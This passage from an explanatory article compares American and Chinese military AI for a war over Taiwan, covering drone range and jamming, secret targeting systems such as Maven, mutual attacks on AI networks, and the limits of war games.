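Geography limits China's advantage in drone manufacturing. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, beyond the range of most small drones. The PLA would have to launch them from ships or build larger, more expensive ones. Drones are also often cheap because a person steers them by radio, which an enemy can jam. Drones that can finish the flight alone are still useful when the radio is jammed, but they require good software as well as good manufacturing.

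### Against each other

Both countries hide some of their best systems. The PLA may have secret targeting software as good as Maven, and the United States may have something better than Maven. Secrecy can also hide failure, since reporters may not learn that a classified programme doesn't work.

Iran was a limited test even of the publicly known systems. Many of the targets there were buildings, which don't move, while the targets in a war over Taiwan would largely be ships, submarines and mobile launchers. China could also attack the infrastructure Maven runs on. According to the Department of Defense, the PLA's main operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", calls for using AI to look for weak points in the American network of sensors, communications and commanders. Jones and colleagues urge the United States to attack PLA networks just as aggressively. Each side would therefore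 be trying to blind the other's AI from the first hour, and neither has had to run its systems under that kind of attack.

War games can't settle how much of either country's effort becomes working military AI. Heath notes that Chinese forces often inflict heavy losses on American ones in simulated wars over Taiwan. But the designers have to decide in advance how well each side's equipment and officers will perform, and nobody knows that about either army's AI.
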